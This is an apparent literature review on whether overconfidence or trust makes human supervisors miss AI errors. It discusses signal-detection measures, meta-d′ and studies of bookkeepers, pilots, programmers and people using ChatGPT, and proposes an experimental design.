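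A reviewer should object when "faulty" fits the evidence better than "right" by a large enough factor. That threshold is the ratio of right to faulty outputs, multiplied by the harm of a false correction relative to that of a missed error. Each harm includes the benefit lost by not making the right decision. If 1% of outputs are faulty, the ratio of right to faulty is 99. If missing an error is also 99 times as bad as a false correction, the two factors cancel, and the reviewer should object as soon as "faulty" fits the evidence better than "right". So nobody can tell whether a reviewer's threshold is too high without knowing the error rate and how harmful each kind of mistake is.

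High confidence in one's own skill could plausibly lower the threshold *c* directly, and high trust in the AI could raise it. The tool's design also matters. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that an AI's recommendation changes how much evidence people consider sufficient, while tools that help people weigh hypotheses leave the threshold about where it is without AI. Overall performance can look the same in both cases, so a study that reports only accuracy may miss the shift.

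Confidence can't by itself change how well reviewers tell faulty outputs from correct ones, but it could lower *d*′ indirectly if it leads them to gather less evidence. Ben Yehuda, Murphy and colleagues predicted that as people became more confident in their knowledge of a task, they would discount feedback and be less willing to pay for it, and three learning experiments supported this. Confidence in knowing a task is closer to skill confidence than to checking confidence, and much of it may have been justified, since it grew as people learned. But a reviewer who feels certain she would spot a mistake could easily stop opening the source documents for the same reason.

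Some limits on *d*′ don't depend on the supervisor's beliefs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which also treats monitoring as signal detection, distinguishes between having accessible, observable and timely signs of a problem and noticing them. If the screen never shows the document the AI misread, even a reviewer who isn't overconfident will miss the error.

The meaning of *c* depends on what a study treats as the signal, so anyone comparing studies should check this. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), the signal is correct advice, so a positive *c* means that people tend to reject the AI's advice. In the table above, the signal is an error, so a positive *c* means that people tend to let the output through.

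### Meta-*d*′

Signal detection also gives a better measure of resolution than the area under the Type 2 ROC curve, described earlier, which depends on how good people are at the task itself. In *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014) give the extreme case of someone who guesses every answer. She is right half the time by luck, and she couldn't tell which guesses were right, however well she knew herself. So a weak reviewer may have poor resolution just because she has so little information to work with.

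Meta-*d*′ corrects for this. Researchers first record how often a person gives each level of confidence when right and when wrong. They then calculate meta-*d*′, which is the *d*′ that an ideal observer, who uses all the available evidence when rating confidence, would need to produce the same pattern. Because meta-*d*′ is on the same scale as the person's actual *d*′, they can divide it by *d*′. A ratio of 1 means that the person uses all the evidence behind their decisions when rating confidence, and a ratio of 0.7 means that the person uses only 70% of it.

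The correction can reverse a conclusion. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, applied both measures to language models. Mistral-Medium-2508 had a smaller area under the curve when judging whether sentences came from speech or writing than DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had when judging whether sentences were positive or negative. Yet Mistral had the higher ratio of meta-*d*′ to *d*′, meaning that it made better use of the information it had, even though it had less. The same could be true of a junior reviewer compared with a senior one.

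Servajean and Servajean used at least 10,000 judgments for each estimate, far more than most reviewers could supply in a study. They also note recent evidence that the ratio depends somewhat on task performance and general confidence, contrary to what researchers had long believed. The method also assumes a yes-or-no task of roughly constant difficulty, but AI errors range from obvious to nearly invisible. For supervisors, meta-*d*′ is probably most useful for comparing groups. Like any measure of resolution, it doesn't measure overconfidence.

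### Bookkeepers without confidence ratings

Companies have logs of millions of reviews, which researchers can use to try to infer confidence from behaviour. In *Knowing What You Know*, Sinha and Pandey (2026), who both work for the accounting software company Docyt, tried this with 541,621 review events from 483 bookkeepers over six months. An AI assigned each transaction to categories, and a bookkeeper confirmed or corrected them. The bookkeepers confirmed 71% of the AI's predictions. A correction "survived" if no other reviewer later overturned it.

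Sinha and Pandey scored each pairing of a bookkeeper with a client business on three habits: the time spent per review, how seldom the bookkeeper revised their own decisions, and how long they kept making the same kind of decision. They then split the pairings with few self-revisions by results. In 1,211 pairings, 99.2% of corrections survived. In the other 577, only 5.2% did, although their average habit score was higher (76.2 against 70.1). Sinha and Pandey call the second group overconfident and its pattern Dunning-Kruger.

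Sinha and Pandey did not ask these bookkeepers how confident they were. They put a pairing in the overconfident group if fewer than 85% of its corrections survived, so the label comes from the outcome it is supposed to explain. Subtracting the detection rate from a confidence score is circular in the same way, but this study has no confidence score at all. They describe the group as faster because its members "are not deliberating at all", but they gave full marks for reviews of 30 to 300 seconds and half marks for reviews under ten seconds, so a high score is weak evidence of haste.

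The survival of corrections is also the wrong outcome for this question. A missed error is a wrong prediction that the bookkeeper confirmed, so this measure doesn't count it. An overturned correction is a false correction or a botched repair, at least in the next reviewer's judgment. A wrong correction also survives if nobody looks at it again.

The second group may have made very few corrections. Bookkeepers made roughly 157,000 corrections across the whole data set, and about 98.4% survived, so about 2,500 were overturned. If the 5.2% describes all of the group's corrections together, its 577 pairings can't have made more than about 2,700, an average of fewer than five each. Many of these bookkeepers may have confirmed nearly every entry, which would also give them high consistency scores. They might well be missing errors, but somebody would have to audit the entries they confirmed to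 find out.

The study does support a narrower point, which Sinha and Pandey also make, that quick, steady, unrevised decisions can come from an expert or from someone who isn't paying attention, and that behaviour logs alone aren't enough to tell which. An employer who promoted reviewers for decisiveness would therefore risk promoting inattentive ones.

### A clean test

The most convincing test would randomly assign reviewers to groups, make some groups more confident than others in their ability to catch errors, and count the errors each group misses. Randomly assigned groups have about the same skill on average, so researchers don't need to subtract reviewers' detection rates from their confidence. Studies that group people by how far they overestimate themselves, as He, Kuiper and Gadiraju did, must account for differences in skill another way.

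The reviewers would check realistic AI output in which researchers have planted known errors. Peh and colleagues found that their AI model refused to state falsehoods on request and sometimes revealed the plan to plant errors, so they add the errors with code after the model has answered. They also include true but surprising statements, because otherwise a reviewer who objected to everything odd would look like an excellent checker.

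Participants would first check a practice batch of AI outputs and estimate what share of its errors they caught. The researchers would then randomly divide them into three equal groups, telling one that they had done better than most reviewers, another that they were average, and the third that they had done worse. Three groups are necessary because people may miss the most errors when their confidence in their checking is either very low or very high.

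Van Marcke, Le Denmat and colleagues (2024) showed in *Manipulating Prior Beliefs Causally Induces Under- and Overconfidence* that this kind of feedback can change people's confidence. In the first of two experiments with 50 students each, participants made simple visual judgments, such as whether a display had more red or blue dots. After every 24 practice trials, they saw a fake score comparing them with other people. Good scores made them more confident in later judgments and bad scores less confident, while their accuracy stayed the same. The second experiment used honest feedback but made the practice easy or hard, with similar results. Easy practice avoids lying, but reviewers who practised only on obvious errors might learn less about subtle ones, so false feedback is probably a better way to separate the effect of confidence from that of skill. Researchers would have to tell participants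 the truth afterwards, and they shouldn't try it on doctors treating real patients.

Feedback doesn't always change beliefs as intended. In *Influencing Confidence*, participants who guessed which of two IKEA products cost more became more confident when told they had been underconfident, but not when told they had done very well. *The effects of false feedback on state memory distrust* (2025) could not confirm that its feedback had changed people's distrust of their memories as expected. If an experiment of this sort finds no effect on missed errors, the feedback may have failed to change anyone's confidence. The researchers should therefore measure confidence again after the feedback and before the main batch. They should ask participants what share of errors they expect to catch as well as how they expect to rank against others, because comparative feedback might change only the expected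 ranking.

Researchers also need to ask reviewers how confident they are in their own skill and how much they trust the AI. A reviewer who hears that she caught an unusual number of errors may conclude that the AI makes a lot of them. She would then trust it less and read more carefully, which could hide any harm from her increased confidence in her checking. Telling every group the same true error rate for the AI would reduce this problem.

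In the main batch, the researchers would record missed errors, false corrections, reading time and which source documents each reviewer opened. Together, these measures would help show how confidence affected the reviews, if it did.

| What happens when checking confidence rises | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| More missed errors, less reading, lower *d*′ | Confident reviewers check less |
| More missed errors, fewer false corrections, same *d*′ | They need more evidence before objecting |
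| Fewer missed errors, more false corrections, same *d*′ | They contradict the AI more readily |
| No clear change in any of these | Any effect is too small for the study to detect |

Only the first two results would support the claim that overconfidence causes missed errors, and only if the reviewers' raised confidence exceeded their actual detection rate. A reviewer who believes she catches 40% of errors but actually catches 60% is still underconfident after feedback raises her estimate to 55%.

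The study would have to be fairly large. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of errors on average, their true detection rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and each of them sees 20 planted errors. The researchers would then need about 220 reviewers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two groups at the usual significance level, or about 55 per group for a ten-point difference.

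## Do overconfident supervisors miss more AI errors?

Nobody has yet shown that overconfident supervisors miss more AI errors. People who are sure of their own skill follow an AI's advice less often, but it is unclear whether this helps them catch more of its errors. One experiment, apparently the only one of its kind, measured people's confidence in their monitoring and then counted the errors they caught. The confident people caught more. High trust in the AI looks more dangerous, since people who trust it tend to watch it less and report thinking less critically about its work.

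### Trust minus self-confidence

In 1994 John Lee and Neville Moray proposed that people hand a task to automation when they trust it more than they trust their own ability to do the task (their skill confidence). Pak, McLaughlin and Baldwin (2016) add, in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust?*, that people whose skill confidence exceeds their trust in the automation will often do without it.

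*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports the experiments behind the idea. Operators ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with three automatic controllers, each of which they could replace with manual control. They rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in working by hand. A statistical model based on these ratings and each operator's personal bias accounted for 61–87% of the variation in how much they used the automatic controllers. That is an unusually good fit, but the time-series model also drew on what each operator had done earlier, and people tend to keep doing what they were already doing.

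Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, also found that people used the automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their self-confidence. This happened both in a simulated warehouse and in a task of spotting hostile ships.

The rule implies the earlier prediction about a reviewer who disagrees with an AI. If she overestimates her own skill, she should miss fewer errors and make more false corrections, unless she trusts the AI even more than her own judgment.

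The rule is less informative about how closely people check, because an operator can leave a machine on automatic and still watch it. Lee found that operators monitored automation more often when they distrusted it. Patton also reviewed earlier studies and found that trust correlated only weakly with using automation or accepting its advice (0.15 on average). It correlated somewhat more strongly, and negatively, with how much people looked at the automation (−0.31), but that figure comes from two studies, one with 35 people and one with six. If that correlation is real, trust may lead people to miss errors mainly by making them look less.

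### Do confident people defer less?

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested skill confidence one answer at a time. Participants answered a reasoning problem, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and then saw the AI's answer. They adopted the AI's answer 82% of the time when their confidence was lowest and 36% of the time when it was highest. This fits the rule, but it doesn't show that overconfidence caused the difference. People tend to be surer of answers that are right, so many of those who kept their own answers may have had good reason to.

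Turning down advice can also make people more confident. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, people who asked for the AI's advice and then didn't rely on it gained more self-confidence than those who relied on it. So if a survey finds that confident people ignore AI advice, they could be confident because they ignored it.

Better evidence comes from an experiment in which luck largely decided who had reason to feel confident. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. Participants did five practice rounds and learned after each whether they had been right. They then did ten harder rounds, with seven or ten seconds to answer. In most of these, they then saw a suggestion, supposedly from an AI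 or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the suggestion was right.

People who got every practice round wrong changed their answer after more than 25% of the AI's suggestions, compared with 18% for people who got every round right. Horowitz and Kahn treat the practice score as a measure of self-confidence, although they didn't ask people how confident they were.

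The practice score seems to have reflected luck more than skill. The average was 2.65 out of 5, hardly better than tossing a coin. Five guesses with a 53% chance of success each have a variance of about 1.25, and the actual variance was 1.46, so luck could account for around 85% of the variation in scores. The practice rounds therefore worked rather like the false feedback in Van Marcke and colleagues' experiments. Some people came to believe, mostly by chance, that they were good at the task, and those people deferred less. Some of the effect could still come from real skill or from paying more attention.

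This makes it fairly credible that confidence in one's own skill reduces deference, but it doesn't settle whether confident people miss fewer errors, because Horowitz and Kahn counted switches to right and wrong suggestions together.

### Overestimators in a logic test

*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) looked at right and wrong AI advice separately. Its 249 participants worked through two batches of six multiple-choice logic problems. They answered each problem alone, saw an AI's answer, and then answered again. The AI was right on four problems in each batch and wrong on two. Some participants also saw highlighted phrases meant to explain the AI's answer, but these made no significant difference.

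After each batch, participants estimated how many of the six problems they had answered correctly with the AI's advice. Because the estimate is about their final answers, it mixes confidence in their own skill with trust in the AI and confidence in their ability to tell good advice from bad. He et al. subtracted the actual score from the estimate and divided people into underestimators, accurate self-raters and overestimators. In the first batch, 101 people were overestimators.

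| First batch | Underestimators | Accurate self-raters | Overestimators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that were right | 72% | 61% | 45% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing with it | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| Switched to the right answer when the AI was right and they had been wrong | 65% | 58% | 27% |
| Kept the right answer when the AI was wrong | 67% | 41% | 27% |

Overestimators switched to the AI's answer significantly less often than either of the other groups, as Lee and Moray's rule would predict. But when the AI's advice was wrong, they kept their right answers only 27% of the time, compared with 41% for accurate self-raters and 67% for underestimators. The rule would predict that overestimators resist wrong advice better than the other groups. Overestimators and accurate self-raters both kept significantly fewer right answers than underestimators, but the difference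 between overestimators and accurate self-raters was not significant.

Taken at face value, the results show that the overestimators turned down good advice and gave in to bad advice. He et al. connect their reluctance to follow the AI with the Dunning-Kruger effect, because 73% of people in the lowest-scoring quarter overestimated themselves, compared with 11% in the highest-scoring quarter.

But He and colleagues used the same six problems to sort people into groups and to score them. Anyone who gives up a right answer loses a point, which makes her more likely to count as an overestimator, however confident she was. This is the circularity described earlier, and here we can estimate how much it distorts the results.

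Suppose everyone is equally able and each final answer has a 57% chance of being right, about the average in the study. People guess their scores at random: 15% guess two, 35% guess three, 35% guess four and 15% guess five. Suppose too that anyone with a right answer facing wrong advice has a 43% chance of keeping it, again about the study's average. Confidence has no effect on anything in this imaginary study. Sorting people as He and colleagues did nevertheless produces these results:

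| | Underestimators | Accurate self-raters | Overestimators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers right, actual study | 72% | 61% | 45% |
| Final answers right, imaginary study | 74% | 58% | 41% |
| Right answers kept, actual study | 67% | 41% | 27% |
| Right answers kept, imaginary study | 62% | 44% | 28% |

The match is so close that the study offers almost no evidence that overestimating oneself leads to missed errors. It doesn't prove that overconfidence was harmless either, because the guesses in the imaginary study are assumed and real people surely differ in ability. Each batch had only two wrong suggestions, so each person had at most two chances to keep a right answer when the AI was wrong. The measure also leaves out AI errors on problems that the person had got wrong alone, and such misses were more common in most of the clinical data described earlier.

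The difference in switching is more robust. Switching to a right answer gains a point and switching to a wrong one loses a point, so sorting people by their scores affects the overall switching rate less. Sorting still affects the rate somewhat, because the AI was right more often than not and people who ignored it tended to score lower. The three groups didn't differ significantly in how much they said they trusted the AI, so self-assessment may have mattered more than distrust. However, *To Err Is AI!* (2024) leaves the question open and argues that underestimating an AI can also contribute to under-reliance.

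### The tutorial

Between the two batches, about half of the participants took a tutorial with four more problems. It gave them the right answers and explained why any wrong answers they chose were wrong. He and colleagues then compared the first batch with the second for the 37 underestimators and 50 overestimators who took the tutorial.

Underestimators' share of correct answers fell significantly, from 73% to 55%. Overestimators improved from 46% to 51%, which was not significant. He et al. suggest that the tutorial may have made underestimators feel superior to the AI by showing them they were better than they thought. Or they may have lost faith in the AI after seeing it make mistakes.

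Regression to the mean is a simpler explanation. People picked for an extreme score tend to score nearer the average next time, even without any intervention. Many of the underestimators had been lucky in the first batch, and many of the overestimators had been unlucky. In the imaginary study, both groups would return to 57% in the second batch. In the real study, the underestimators scored almost exactly that and the overestimators scored a little lower, perhaps because the overestimators were slightly less able on average.

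The same explanation accounts for much of the apparent improvement in self-assessment. Among people who had misjudged their scores before the tutorial, the average misjudgement fell from 1.67 problems to 1.14 afterwards. If the imaginary participants guessed afresh in the second batch, their average misjudgement would fall from 1.59 to 1.19 without any tutorial.

The share of right answers that underestimators kept against wrong advice fell from 72% to 30%, while the share for overestimators rose from 29% to 52%. Regression to the mean would bring the two groups closer together, but it doesn't explain why their order reversed. The tutorial may have had some effect, although the groups were small and each person had at most two relevant problems.

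When He and colleagues compared everyone who took the tutorial with everyone who didn't, they found no significant effect on accuracy or reliance in the second batch. They suggest that the benefit to overestimators and the harm to underestimators cancelled out, but a tutorial with no effect would produce the same result. Comparing overestimators who took the tutorial with overestimators who didn't would be a better test, because regression to the mean should affect both groups equally. Studies that deliberately calibrate people's self-confidence, such as *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), address the question more directly.

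### Confident monitors

*The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* (Prinzel, 2002), a NASA report, comes closest to measuring how confident people are in their own checking. Thirty people, most of them training for a private pilot's licence, spent half an hour watching pairs of lines on a screen and pressing a key when the lines were slightly taller than usual. They received no feedback. They then filled in a questionnaire about how confident they were in their ability to do this kind of monitoring. Prinzel split them into a more confident half and a less confident half, which had been about equally good at spotting the taller lines.

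A week later, the participants began two days of simulated flight tasks. They kept a moving circle on a target with a joystick, balanced fuel between tanks, and supervised an automated system that corrected faults on four gauges. When the system missed a fault, a gauge's pointer moved out of range while the light stayed green, and the participant had ten seconds to notice. In one condition, the system always caught 14 of every 16 faults. In the other, it alternated between catching 14 and nine of every 16.

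The confident half did much better, scoring 0.89 to the less confident half's 0.74 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Prinzel's formula averages the detection rate with the share of non-faults that a person leaves alone. If nobody had raised false alarms, these scores would mean that the confident half caught about 78% of the faults the system missed and the less confident half about 48%. The less confident participants did worst when the system's reliability was constant.

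If confidence in their checking made people careless, we would expect the opposite. Prinzel had predicted that people with little confidence in their monitoring would trust the automation more and become complacent. Or they may have seen little point in checking. Both explanations suggest that supervisors can have too little confidence in their checking, and that telling people how bad they are at it could backfire.

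Prinzel called confidence a "double-edged" sword because confident participants turned down help when the work got harder. Participants could hand the joystick task over to automation. Under high workload, 87% of the less confident half did so, but none of the confident half did, and the confident half rated the work as more demanding. This looks like overconfidence in their ability to do everything at once. Prinzel writes that the less confident participants did better than the confident ones under high workload. But the reported detection scores combine high and low workload, so the report gives no figures to show that confident participants missed more faults because they turned down automation.

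There are good reasons to be cautious about the main result too. Prinzel measured confidence without asking people what share of the faults they expected to catch, so some of the confident half may have judged their ability correctly. The groups were equally good at watching lines, but the confident people may have been better at doing three tasks at once. The size of the effect is also hard to believe. The reported statistics imply a gap of nearly six standard deviations between two groups of about fifteen people, so the worst of the confident monitors would have beaten the best of the others. A short questionnaire almost never predicts behaviour that well. Someone should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the result.

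### Confidence after the work is done

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured people's confidence in their checking before a task and their detection of errors after it. Recent studies mostly wait until people have finished to ask how confident they are. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers complete six Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning it passed the automatic checks but broke a requirement or failed on an unusual case. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

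The programmers failed to fix the defect in 43 of the 71 tasks with usable results. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

This is alarming for anyone who relies on a reviewer's assurance, but it doesn't show that confidence caused the misses. A programmer who hasn't noticed a defect has little reason to doubt the code, however modest she is. High confidence was also understandable overall, since silent defects remained in only about a fifth of all 214 solutions. The programmers' main problem was poor resolution, meaning that their confidence was barely lower when they were wrong. Those who didn't fix the defect averaged 4.12, against 4.30 for those who did, in the first half of the study, and 3.94 against 4.22 in the second.

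Programmers' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative than their confidence. They rated their thoroughness at 4.14 on average when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they didn't. Sixteen people fixed one defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they fixed. They may have felt more thorough because they had found something. Tasks in which programmers fixed the defect also took longer, 10.8 minutes on average compared with 5.8 for the others, but some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. Still, a manager would probably learn more by asking "How carefully did you check this compared with your usual work?" than by asking "Are you sure?"

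Halfway through, Dissanayake and colleagues showed the programmers how their first three solutions had turned out. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, while their average confidence on those tasks fell only slightly, from 4.17 to 4.09. Practice may explain the improvement just as well as the feedback does.

Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, asked students and academic staff whether they thought their ChatGPT-assisted solutions to maths problems were right and whether they could prove it. On the hardest problem, the share who believed their solution was right was 35 percentage points higher than the share of correct answers, which is a sign of overconfidence. Fewer people thought they could prove their solution was right. But the last round had only 23 participants, and the researchers ran no statistical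 tests and didn't examine whether the people surest of their checking made the most mistakes.

Lee and colleagues did ask about all three beliefs separately in their survey of 319 knowledge workers. The workers described 936 occasions when they had used generative AI at work and reported thinking critically on 59% of them. They also rated each belief for each task on a five-point scale.

| One point more of | Change in the odds of reporting critical thinking |
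|---|---|
| Skill confidence | up about 30% |
| Checking confidence | up about 36% |
| Trust in the AI for that task | down about 50% |

The figures come from the coefficients of a single regression, so each shows the association with one belief when the other two are held constant. Critical thinking was associated with workers' trust in the AI for the task at hand, but not significantly with their general trust in generative AI. A reviewer who is sceptical about AI in general may therefore still approve its output too readily on tasks she thinks it does well.

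The result for confidence in checking is in the same direction as Prinzel's. People who feel able to judge the AI's work say they judge it more. But Lee and colleagues didn't measure missed errors, and we can't infer them from the workers' reports. Someone who thinks highly of her own abilities may also report critical thinking she didn't do, or misremember an occasion from last month. The survey also counted some activities as critical thinking that don't catch mistakes in the answer, such as writing a better prompt. And it didn't test whether workers' confidence was justified, so it can't separate overconfident workers from competent ones.

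### Familiarity with AI

Supervisors might also be overconfident because they know a little about AI and think they know a lot, as Horowitz and Kahn argue about their aircraft experiment. They scored people's background in AI and found that those with a moderate amount followed the AI's suggestions most often. In their statistical model, the rate of switching is 20% at the lowest score, rises to a peak of 25% and falls to 16% at the highest score. They call this a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners learn enough to trust AI but too little to recognise its limits.

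The data can't support that reading because the researchers didn't ask participants how much they thought they knew, so nobody can tell who overestimated their knowledge. The background score was also a weak measure of actual knowledge. Two-fifths of it came from having heard or read about AI, two-fifths from experience with programming or with applications that the person believed used AI, and one-fifth from a two-question quiz. Only 25 of the 9,016 participants got both questions right.

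The drop in switching at high background scores is also smaller than it looks. The model's coefficients give a switching rate of 16% for a score of 1, but nobody scored above about 0.9, where the predicted rate is about 19%. The predicted rate peaks at a score of about 0.42, and more than three-quarters of participants scored below that, so for most people more background went with more switching. The raw averages peak earlier, at around 0.2, so it is uncertain where switching starts to fall, or how sharply.

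Half-informed people may have switched more often because they were following good suggestions, which isn't necessarily a bias. In a separate analysis, Horowitz and Kahn compared switches to the right answer with switches away from it. Among people who had done badly in practice, about half of the switches by those with little background in AI were to the right answer, compared with nearly 70% by those with a lot. Familiarity with AI may have helped these people choose when to follow it, which would matter more for missed errors than how often they followed it.

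Dissanayake and colleagues found that programmers who often used AI agents were no more likely to fix silent defects than those who seldom did. However, programmers who rated their own Python skill higher fixed more of the defects. Self-described beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

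## Does working with AI make people overconfident?

Working with AI makes people more confident in their answers. Whether it makes them overconfident depends mostly on how often the AI is right. When researchers made the AI wrong nearly every time, people's confidence more than doubled while their accuracy fell to about a third. When the AI was right two-thirds of the time, people overestimated their scores by just as much as people working without AI did. There is little evidence that using AI inflates people's confidence in their own skill, and hardly anyone has measured how it affects their confidence in checking the AI's work.

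### Logic problems with ChatGPT

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, gave people 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. In the first study, 246 participants had to consult ChatGPT-4o at least once per problem. They solved 13.0 problems on average, compared with 9.5 for 3,543 people who had done the same problems without AI in earlier research, but they estimated that they had solved 16.5. Fernandes and colleagues report a gain of three points and an overestimate of four, though by these averages both are about 3.5.

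This doesn't show that the AI caused the overestimate, because people also overrate themselves on these problems without it. The second study, with 452 participants, therefore included a group without AI. Participants could also earn a bonus for accurate guesses.

| Second study | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 20 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Problems people thought they had solved | 17.1 | 13.6 |
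| Overestimate | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Resolution (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.62 | 0.61 |

ChatGPT raised people's scores and their guesses of those scores by almost the same amount, so the people who used it were no more overconfident than the others. Their confidence was also no worse a guide to which answers were right, though it was a poor guide in both groups. AI users had looked about twice as biased as people without AI in the first study only because the earlier sample of people without AI was less overconfident than the new one. These results call for some caution because the researchers excluded 43 of the 250 people without AI and only five of the 250 with it, mostly for finishing too quickly. The excluded people might have judged themselves differently.

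The weakest performers still overestimated themselves most when using AI, although Fernandes and colleagues also concluded that AI removed this usual gradient by skill. In the first study, the lowest-scoring group overestimated by 4.5 points and the highest-scoring group by 1.7. In the second, the difference between the bottom and top groups, measured in standard deviations, was about half as large with AI as without it. The gradient disappears only in a statistical model that estimates whether people's guesses rise more slowly than their skill. ChatGPT also narrowed the spread of scores, which left less of a gradient to find. The flatter gradient doesn't mean that people judged themselves better, since the correlation between guesses and scores with AI was only about 0.3.

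The finding about AI literacy is weaker still. People who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores slightly more, with a correlation of about 0.2 in both studies. In Aalto University's press release *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, the researcher Robin Welsch calls this "a very striking effect", but a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the variation. The paper advises caution because the correlations are small. The researchers also didn't test what participants knew about AI. People who generally think well of themselves would overrate both their technical knowledge and their test scores, even if knowing about AI had no effect on their judgment.

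### Film trivia with a wrong AI

When AI is wrong, it can make people badly overconfident. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the cartoon *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. Some had access to an AI. The researchers chose details that people seldom write about online, and a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that almost always got them wrong.

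In the experiment with the largest effect, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions and people with AI declined 3%. In the three later experiments, when no money was at stake, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%.

Only one experiment measured confidence. Without AI, people's average confidence in their answers was 30 out of 100 and they were right 28% of the time, so their confidence about matched their accuracy. With AI, their average confidence was 76 and they were right 10% of the time. Participants were asked "How confident are you about your answer?", so the ratings don't separate confidence in their own skill from trust in the AI. Most participants knew little about the films, so their ratings with AI probably reflect trust in it.

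On at least 18 in every 100 questions, people also got the answer wrong with the AI when they would have got it right alone. They scored about as well as someone who copied the AI every time. The graders accepted one of the AI's 18 stored answers, a green turtle, and may have accepted another, a white football kit with blue trim, so copying them all would have scored between 6% and 11%.

Paying for accuracy helped a little. In some groups, participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. They asked the AI for help less often, and their accuracy with AI rose to about 16%. When the researchers reminded them of the payments before every question, people with AI declined 8% of the questions instead of 2%, but people without AI declined 41%. Under these rules, people should answer only if they think they are more likely to be right than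 wrong. Yet based on the published averages, a typical person with AI would lose 36 cents over the six questions, compared with 3 cents for a typical person without it.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the AI was wrong, relying on it can't have been sensible delegation. But participants had no way of knowing that they had been given a bad adviser. Trusting a chatbot about films is reasonable if it is usually right about them, and many chatbots are. When the researchers put the same six questions to GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, both gave acceptable answers to five of them, so someone who was 76% confident in those answers would have been slightly underconfident.

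So the experiments don't measure how overconfident people are in ordinary use. Marcoccia and colleagues also note that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right. But the rigged questions do show that a fluent wrong answer doesn't make people wary. That matters for supervision even if such answers are rare, because a supervisor's job is to catch them. Shaw and Nave, whom Marcoccia and colleagues cite, ran experiments in which they secretly varied whether the AI was right. There too, people who consulted the AI when it was wrong became less accurate and more confident.

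### Stated confidence and long explanations

People may also take on the confidence that an AI expresses. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, asked 270 people to make three rounds of 40 predictions about other people's incomes. Participants worked alone in the first round, with an AI that stated its confidence in the second, and alone again in the third. The AI advised some participants, worked as an equal partner with others, and made the decisions while the rest supervised. Half the groups learned after each prediction whether it was right.

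People's confidence in their own predictions moved towards the AI's during the second round and stayed closer to it in the third, when they no longer had the AI. Feedback reduced this drift. Because people worked without the AI in the first and third rounds, the study measured their confidence in their own skill more directly than most studies do. But every group worked with the AI in the second round, so practice could explain some of the change.

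People whose confidence drifts towards an AI's can become more or less overconfident, depending on how confident the AI is. Suppose a reviewer is right 70% of the time and 80% confident. Working with an AI whose stated confidence is 95% might raise hers to 88%, making her more overconfident. If the AI's stated confidence is 60%, hers might fall to 72%, which would improve her calibration without making her any better at the task.

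The drift could still harm her resolution. If her confidence on each case follows the AI's, a manager can learn less from it about which cases she herself is likely to get wrong. Li and colleagues point out that this would undermine any arrangement that gives each decision to whoever is more confident, since the person and the AI would tend to be confident about the same cases.

Long explanations also seem to raise people's confidence, but in the AI rather than in themselves. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people language models' answers to exam and trivia questions, each with an explanation, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was right. With the models' ordinary explanations, participants tended to overestimate it. In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied the length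 of the explanations and the certainty they expressed. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers even when the answers were no more accurate.

The size of the overestimate is hard to generalise, because the researchers deliberately included many questions about which the models were unsure. The models got only 50–63% of the questions right, probably fewer than participants had reason to expect. The effect of length doesn't have this problem, since it comes from comparing explanations with each other. A supervisor who takes length as a sign of quality will be most reassured by the AI that writes the most, and developers can easily make an AI write more. (Matching the wording to the model's internal confidence made people's estimates more accurate. Whether displaying an AI's confidence helps reviewers catch errors is a question about checking procedures.)

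### Advice that contradicts people

AI advice can also make people less confident. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes an experiment by Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld with 440 people. After a short conversation, participants decided how much money to give another player and predicted how much that player had given them. They rated their confidence, saw what they believed was an AI's estimate, and made a final prediction. The researchers always set the estimate above or below the person's own prediction. People were less confident after seeing it, and those who rejected it lost the most confidence.

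This is the opposite of what happened in the film experiments, perhaps because people got the AI's advice at a different point. Participants in the film experiments mostly had no answer until the AI gave them one. Soleimanof and Neufeld's participants had already committed to an answer when the AI contradicted it. Supervisors who judge a case before seeing the AI's answer might therefore become less sure when it differs from their own, while those who read the AI's answer first might feel surer than they should.

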